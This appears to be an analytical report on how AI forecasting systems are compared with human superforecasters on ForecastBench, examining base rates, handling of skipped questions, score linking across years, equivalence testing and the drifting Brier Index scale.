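A stronger test is whether better forecasters score better on the questions, since neither ability nor research would help predict pure coin tosses. Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on their set and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179 (lower is better). On a sample of 500 questions, giving Gemini 3 Pro extra research on related smaller questions improved its score from 0.141 to 0.132, though the difference could have been chance.

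### Historical base rates

A base rate doesn't depend on other forecasters, so a mistake that all AIs share can't affect it. For each group of questions, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses the share of events that happened as its reference. This tests whether a model does better than a forecast that gives every question in the group that same probability.

In Bosse and colleagues' set, 29% of questions resolved Yes, so always answering 29% would have scored 0.206. All five AI combinations they compared did better, the weakest by 0.027. A single base rate adjusts for how often events happened across the set, but not for how hard each question was.

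The result also depends on how the analyst groups the questions. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, questions about whether it will happen within three months almost always resolve No. Suppose that such questions made up a fifth of a set and 3% of them resolved Yes, while the overall share was still 29%. Using separate base rates for the two groups would improve the reference's score from 0.206 to 0.189. A model that had learned only this pattern would appear skilled because it would beat the single base rate by 0.017, which is more than Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 0.015 over GPT-5.

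Smaller groups capture more such patterns but create another problem if the base rate comes from the questions being scored. With n questions in a group, the expected Brier score of such a base rate is

p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n).

A base rate calculated from the same questions it is scored on uses hindsight, which makes its expected Brier score too low. In a group of ten questions, the score is 10% too low. In a group of one, the base rate is always 0 or 100% and always correct. A base rate from n earlier questions avoids this hindsight, but it may be out of date. Its expected score is also p(1 − p)(1 + 1/n), where p is the probability that each question resolves yes, compared with p(1 − p) for a forecast of p itself.

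### A forecaster's own expected score

A forecaster who gives an event probability q implicitly expects a Brier score of q(1 − q). Comparing the actual score with this number seems to adjust for difficulty, because someone who answered only easy questions would also expect a low score. The comparison requires no other forecaster and no history.

The comparison measures overconfidence, however, rather than skill. If the true probability is p, the expected difference between the actual score and the forecaster's own expected score is

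(p − q)(1 − 2q).

The average is zero for a forecaster that knows the true probabilities, but also for one that always says 50% without reading the questions. A positive average is a sign of overconfidence, and a negative one usually means the forecaster was too cautious.

A forecaster can also game the comparison by reporting a q halfway between p and 50%, which minimizes the expected difference. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance can report 65% and get an expected difference of −0.045, whereas an honest forecast would get 0. The measure is therefore unsuitable for ranking or training forecasters, though it is still useful for diagnosing a forecaster's confidence.

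### Skipped questions

Even when a good reference exists, a forecaster may not have answered the question. The organiser can leave the question out of that forecaster's average or fill the gap with some other forecast. For two questions, the table gives the expected score relative to the market under each choice, assuming the market price is exactly right and the forecaster would have been 15 points too high. Lower scores are better.

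| Treatment of the question | Price of 10% | Price of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster answers | +0.0225 | +0.0225 |
| Organiser fills the gap with the market price | 0 | 0 |
| Organiser fills the gap with 50% | +0.16 | 0 |

Replacing a missing forecast with the market price lets any forecaster who is worse than the market gain by skipping questions. Replacing it with 50%, as ForecastBench now does, penalizes skipping heavily on near-certain questions and not at all on questions with even odds. A service failure during a batch of near-certain questions would therefore hurt an entrant much more than the same failure during a batch of uncertain ones.

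Filling in skipped questions with 50% has the advantage of giving forecasters no reason to skip on purpose. Skipping scores the same as submitting 50%, and under a proper score, a forecaster's expected score is at least as good when it reports its true belief. In the example with a price of 50%, skipping would have helped the forecaster only because it was wrong without knowing it.

If the organiser leaves the question out and uses raw Brier scores, a forecaster can improve its average by skipping coin tosses, as in the earlier mixed benchmark. Subtracting a reference removes most of this gain, since the market also scores about 0.25 on a coin toss. The forecaster could still gain by skipping questions on which it expects to score worse than the market.

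FABench reports raw scores and leaves out the questions a model skips. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, two OpenAI models, declined some questions, mostly political ones. With full access to search, Astra ranked first with a Brier Index of 58.4, just ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 58.0. If Astra had declined ten questions, an average Brier score of 0.27 on them would have been enough to erase its lead. Comparing Astra and DeepSeek only on questions both answered would avoid this problem, but it would provide little evidence of how well they forecast politics.

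Filled-in forecasts can also distort the estimate of a question's difficulty. If nine entrants score 0.01 on an easy question and the organiser fills in a forecast of 50% for a tenth entrant, the average score rises from 0.01 to 0.034. The question looks more than three times as hard as it was, which helps everyone who answered it when they are compared with forecasters who faced other questions. Dominus left filled-in forecasts out of the analysis for all entrants.

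## Comparing today's AI with a human panel from 2024

ForecastBench's human reference forecast dates from July 2024, when superforecasters answered 200 questions. Today's AI systems have answered none of those questions. On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless reported that AI had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters on the benchmark.

That conclusion follows only if the 2024 panel's adjusted score reliably measures how well superforecasters forecast. The difficulty adjustment must also make that score comparable with scores on 2026 questions, without much error. Finally, the lack of a significant difference must be evidence that there is little or no difference.

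### The July 2026 results

The best AI system on the Tournament leaderboard came from Cassi. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of this system and three other entries with that of the superforecasters and found no statistically significant differences. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

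AI systems matched the panel on dataset questions in May. Cassi first ranked above the panel on market questions on 29 June, according to Dominus. The organisers consider market questions the better test of human-like forecasting because they often require judgement about one-off events, while language models are good at looking up data and base rates.

Seventeen entries also ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which scores only dataset questions and lists an entry after about ten days. These 17 results aren't independent evidence, because every entry is compared with the same panel score, and all of them benefit if the panel was unlucky in 2024. The preliminary rankings can also reverse. Four Google DeepMind models were above the panel in March 2026, but Good Judgment found that three had fallen below it by mid-April.

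In the July announcement, the organisers cautioned that their extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable over time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping confidence intervals fit parity better than an AI lead. Other accounts were less careful. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* mentioned the parity finding in September without these caveats, and Astral Codex Ten wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on questions like ForecastBench's. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, did explain that parity here means "statistically indistinguishable".

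### How reliable the panel's score is

The overall score gives equal weight to market and dataset questions. For the superforecasters, Dominus counts 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset question. The panel answered only 200 questions in all, so the 521 must include the same questions at several forecast horizons.

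With so few market questions, one outcome can noticeably change an average score. Suppose the market gave an event a 30% chance and the panel gave it 50%. The panel's adjusted score on that question is −0.24 if the event happens and +0.16 if it doesn't. Reversing the outcome would change the panel's average by 0.40/57 = 0.007, which is more than Cassi's lead over the panel on market questions.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the comparison, argues that the panel's working conditions hurt its performance. The superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project's randomised trials, teams consistently did better than individuals.

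The humans couldn't update their forecasts as news came in, but neither could the AI systems, because ForecastBench takes only one forecast per market question from them too. The humans' lack of teamwork is a better objection to the comparison, since an AI entry may combine any number of models. A reader of Bastani and colleagues made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd favours the humans. That was a fair point about GPT-4.5 in October 2025, but it doesn't apply to Cassi, which combines several models.

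Good Judgment also objects to the small number of forecasters per question. With the independent errors of 12 percentage points assumed earlier, going from eight forecasters to 16, Good Judgment's usual minimum, would improve the panel's expected Brier score by 0.0009, or about 0.2 points on the Brier Index. Cassi's market lead in August was 1.0 points. More forecasters working in the same way probably wouldn't have put the panel back in front, though having them work in teams might have.

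Another complaint is that AI developers now know the templates and data sources behind the dataset questions and can build tools for them, whereas the panel first saw the questions in 2024. The organisers concede that language models may have an advantage on these questions, and they planned to update them in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment replies that some market questions are much the same, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. A sports database can answer that question only after the matches have been played. The complaint is stronger for a question about a month's average temperature, because much of the relevant data may already exist when forecasts are due.

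### Carrying the score to 2026

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues conceded that the comparison between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was "fully extrapolated". On dataset questions, a longer chain of models links newer systems to the panel.

ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate question difficulty one year after the model's training cutoff. Any model that took part in July 2024 had therefore stopped contributing to the estimates by July 2025, while any model still contributing in May 2026 had a training cutoff after May 2025. These two groups could have overlapped for only about two months, and only if a developer released a model almost as soon as its training data ended. If language models are the only links between the human panel and Cassi's May 2026 entry, the chain almost certainly includes at least three of them.

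If those three models each got worse by 0.005, as in the earlier example, the total error would be 0.015. That would overstate Cassi's performance by about nine months of progress on dataset questions, at the 0.020 a year that Bastani and colleagues estimated. The 0.005 is only an assumption, but an error of that size wouldn't be visible in the leaderboard's rankings.

On market questions, market prices connect the 2024 panel's scores to those of today's AI. The panel's adjusted score of −0.0173 is its lead over 2024 prices, so using it in 2026 assumes that prices are still equally hard to beat. Cassi scores −0.0220, which is 0.0047 better than the panel. If prices have become harder to beat by 0.005, the same superforecasters would score only −0.0123 today, and Cassi's lead would roughly double. If prices have become easier to beat by 0.005, the panel would score −0.0223 and roughly match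 Cassi.

Prediction market prices may have become harder to beat now that AI forecasters trade in these markets. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch and one of Preseen's developers have made money on Kalshi. ForecastBench doesn't take questions from Kalshi, but it does take them from Polymarket, where similar traders may be active.

Subtraction also assumes the panel would keep the same lead on easier questions. The market's Brier score was 0.1003 on the panel's 57 questions and 0.0769 on the whole pool. If the panel's lead shrank in proportion to the market's error, it would be 0.0133 instead of 0.0173, and the panel's market index in August would be 74.8 instead of 75.6. The true correction is probably smaller, because Dominus's reweighting by price had almost no effect, which suggests that part of the 0.1003 comes from traders' bad luck.

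### Why a non-significant difference is weak evidence of equality

For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a one-sided p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a gap of 1.1 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 3.0 standard errors. The data are therefore consistent with no gap and with one nearly three times as large as observed. The p-value is not the probability that the two forecasters are equally accurate. Cassi's observed gap was only about 0.2 standard errors, but this is weak evidence of similar accuracy unless the standard error is small. On a benchmark with ten questions, almost any competent system would be statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

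Dominus's intervals for market questions make it possible to estimate the standard error. They imply 0.0086 for the superforecasters' adjusted score and 0.0089 for Cassi's. The two answered different questions, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.0086² + 0.0089²) = 0.0124.

A one-sided test at the 5% level would then be significant only if the observed gap were about 0.020 or more. Superforecasters led GPT-4.5 by about that much overall in October 2025. If their true advantage were that size, the test would fail to detect it about half the time.

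Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a participant in a Forecasting Research Institute survey who warned that with enough evaluations, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Suppose 20 entries are each truly worse than the panel's score by one standard error of the entry's own score. Each then has a 16% chance of ranking above the panel. If their errors were independent, at least one would do so 97% of the time. Entries answer many of the same questions, which lowers this figure, but the best of many entries will still tend to look better than it is.

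### What an equivalence test would need

In an equivalence test, the analyst assumes that the two forecasters differ by an amount that matters and tests whether the data rule this out. The analyst has to choose the largest unimportant difference, called the margin, before seeing the results. The forecasters count as equivalent at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

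For Cassi and the superforecasters on market questions, the difference is −0.0047, with a 90% interval from −0.025 to +0.016. They would fail the test with a margin of 0.010 and would need a margin of just over 0.025 to pass. That larger margin equals more than a year and a half of progress at the overall rate Bastani and colleagues estimated.

The interval supports the more limited claim that, on market questions, Cassi probably isn't worse than the panel by more than 0.016. Even this claim somewhat favors Cassi, because the calculation ignores errors in linking and any dependence between questions, and it uses the entry that had already ranked first.

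The 2024 human panel also limits how precise the test can become. If all 90 of the panel's market questions eventually resolved, the standard error of its score would fall to about 0.0069. Even then, and even if Cassi's score were known exactly, the test would need a margin of about 0.020 to have an 80% chance of showing that two truly equal forecasters are equivalent. More AI forecasts can't reduce that margin, because the remaining uncertainty is in the human panel's score.

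Giving an AI system the panel's original questions would avoid linking and allow a paired comparison. But a system built after 2024 would have to answer them retrospectively, and later information could leak in. In November 2025, Alur and colleagues claimed results on ForecastBench "statistically indistinguishable" from those of superforecasters. Metaculus reviewed several such claims, including one of a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111 for the superforecaster median on two resolved rounds. It didn't accept them as conclusive evidence that any bot equals a superforecaster, and called for live tournaments instead.

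### How the published scale moves

The superforecasters' market index on the leaderboard fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed.

The fall comes from the constant that ForecastBench adds back after subtracting difficulty. This constant, C, is the average difficulty of all resolved market questions. Murphy gives the formula for the published figure:

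adjusted Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(average adjusted score)),

where the average adjusted score includes C, and a negative value counts as zero. The table works through the two dates, using the figures in Dominus.

| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty, C | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' score relative to the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Sum | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
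| Square root of the sum | 0.197 | 0.244 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index of a forecaster who matches the market | 76.3 | 72.3 |

C rose by about 37% because the questions that resolved in those four months had larger market errors than the earlier ones. Dominus says the pool got harder, which may be true, but C measures realised errors, so a run of surprising outcomes would also raise it.

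Even the superforecasters' lead over the market shrank on the published scale, from 4.0 points to 3.3. The square root function is steeper at small values, so the same Brier difference produces a larger gap in index points when C is low.

A change in C can't reverse the ranking, because it adds the same amount to everybody's score before the square root. With April's C, Cassi would still have been ahead of the superforecasters, by about 1.2 points instead of 1.0. But comparing figures from different dates can be misleading. Cassi's 76.6 in August is well below the superforecasters' 80.3 in April, even though Cassi had the better adjusted score.

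The moving scale also hid most of the AI improvement over those months. In April the best AI system had a market index of 75.8, so Cassi's 76.6 in August looks like a gain of less than one point. If C had been at its August value in April, the April system would have scored 71.8, and the gain would have been nearly five points.

Percentages have the same problem. In April, Good Judgment converted the index back into Brier scores of 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. Both scores include C. With August's value of C, the same forecasts would score 0.060 and 0.079, and the AI's error would be only 33% larger, although the difference between the scores would still be 0.020.

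Adding back C also means that a perfect forecaster may not score 100 and one that always answers 50% may not score 50. If a perfect forecaster's questions had an average difficulty of 0.050 and C was 0.0769, its adjusted score would be 0 − 0.050 + 0.0769 = 0.0269, which gives an index of 84. A program that answered 50% to all of the panel's 57 resolved market questions would score about 52.

Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score relative to the market, since that relative score doesn't depend on C. Fixing C at its value on a chosen date would also work, and would keep the 0 to 100 scale.

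### The square root and honest forecasting

On 5 March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew the claim that the Brier Index is strictly proper. The claim rested on the index ranking scores in the same order as the Brier score, but preserving the order isn't enough. A proper score stays proper if you multiply it by a positive constant or add a constant, but a nonlinear transformation such as a square root can make it improper.

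The distortion arises because the average of a square root differs from the square root of an average. If a forecaster's mean Brier score has expected value μ and variance v, the expected square root is roughly

√μ − v / (8μ^1.5).

Because the index subtracts the square root of the score, a more variable score gives a higher expected index. Moving a forecast further from 50% makes the score more variable, so entrants have a reason to exaggerate.

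The size of this incentive depends on the number of questions. For N independent questions that each have a true probability p, combining this approximation with the formulas for the mean and variance of a Brier score gives a best forecast of about

p + (2p − 1) / (2N).

For events with a 70% chance, the approximation gives a best forecast of about 72% with ten questions and 70.04% with 500. It fails for a single question, where the best forecast is 100%. It agrees with the simulation in the correction, where the best forecast was already very close to 70% with ten questions. The incentive to exaggerate is stronger when questions are related, since 500 related questions may contain only as much independent information as 50, but even then the best forecast would be 70.4%.

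Entrants therefore have little to gain by exaggerating. For anyone reading the published figures, the movement of C matters much more.

### Parity projections

The organisers published three projections of when the best language models would match superforecasters overall. For each projection, they fitted a straight line to the scores of successive leading models and extended it to the superforecasters' score.

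| Published | Scale | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Brier score | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| March 2026 | Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
| March 2026 | Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues also projected separate dates for dataset questions (June 2026) and market questions (March 2026). Oddly, both dates are earlier than the overall one. This is probably because different models led on the two halves, o3 on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions. For the overall projection, one model had to do well on both.

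Between October and March, the gap between the superforecasters and the best model shrank from 0.020 to 0.017, or about 0.007 a year. This is less than half the estimated trend, which helps explain why the projected date moved back by four months.

The further move to May 2027 came from the change of scale, not from new results. Kučinskas and colleagues explain that a trend can't be a straight line on both scales. A Brier improvement from 0.131 to 0.115 is worth 2.3 index points, while an equal improvement from 0.103 to 0.087 is worth 2.6. Steady improvement in Brier score therefore looks like acceleration on the index, and a straight line fitted to past index values tends to reach the target later than one fitted to Brier scores. They had no strong evidence that either scale gives a straighter trend.

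The projections also depend heavily on which models are included. The index rose 2.4 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and Grok 4.20 in October 2025, leaving a gap of 2.7 points. A line through just those two models reaches parity around the end of 2026, about five months earlier than the fitted line does.

The organisers announced likely parity in July 2026, before all three projected dates but within all three intervals. This supports the projections less than it appears to. They estimated when the trend line would reach the superforecasters' score, but the July claim required only that the remaining difference not be significant, which a system can achieve while still behind.

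In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. According to Good Judgment, many of those who gave early dates doubted the milestone would mean much. One superforecaster thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI.

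### The new superforecaster round

As of 5 December 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute did not appear to have published results from the superforecaster round it had planned for the autumn, and it was unclear whether the superforecasters had made their forecasts. The latest dated standings, from 10 August 2026, cover only market questions, on which Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6.

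Other live contests suggest that the best AI systems are at least close to strong human forecasters. In summer 2026, the Pros had a small lead over the Metaculus bot team. Wilson gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for that lead, though a non-significant lead is again weak evidence of equality. In September, an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future compares such tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests.

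In a new round, humans and current AI systems could answer the same unresolved questions, so comparing them wouldn't require linking, but the comparison would start to go out of date immediately. Good Judgment warns that repeating the 2024 design would "merely reset the clock". It would prefer a continuing contest in which forecasters can update their forecasts and public and private decision-makers choose the questions.

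The number of questions also limits how precise the comparison can be. Suppose that each side's score relative to the market varies as much from question to question as the 2024 panel's did, and that the two sides' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Another round with 90 market questions would then need an equivalence margin of about 0.020 to have an 80% chance of showing that the two sides are equivalent. A margin of 0.010 would require about 360 market questions for the same chance, all resolved, independent and forecast by both sides.
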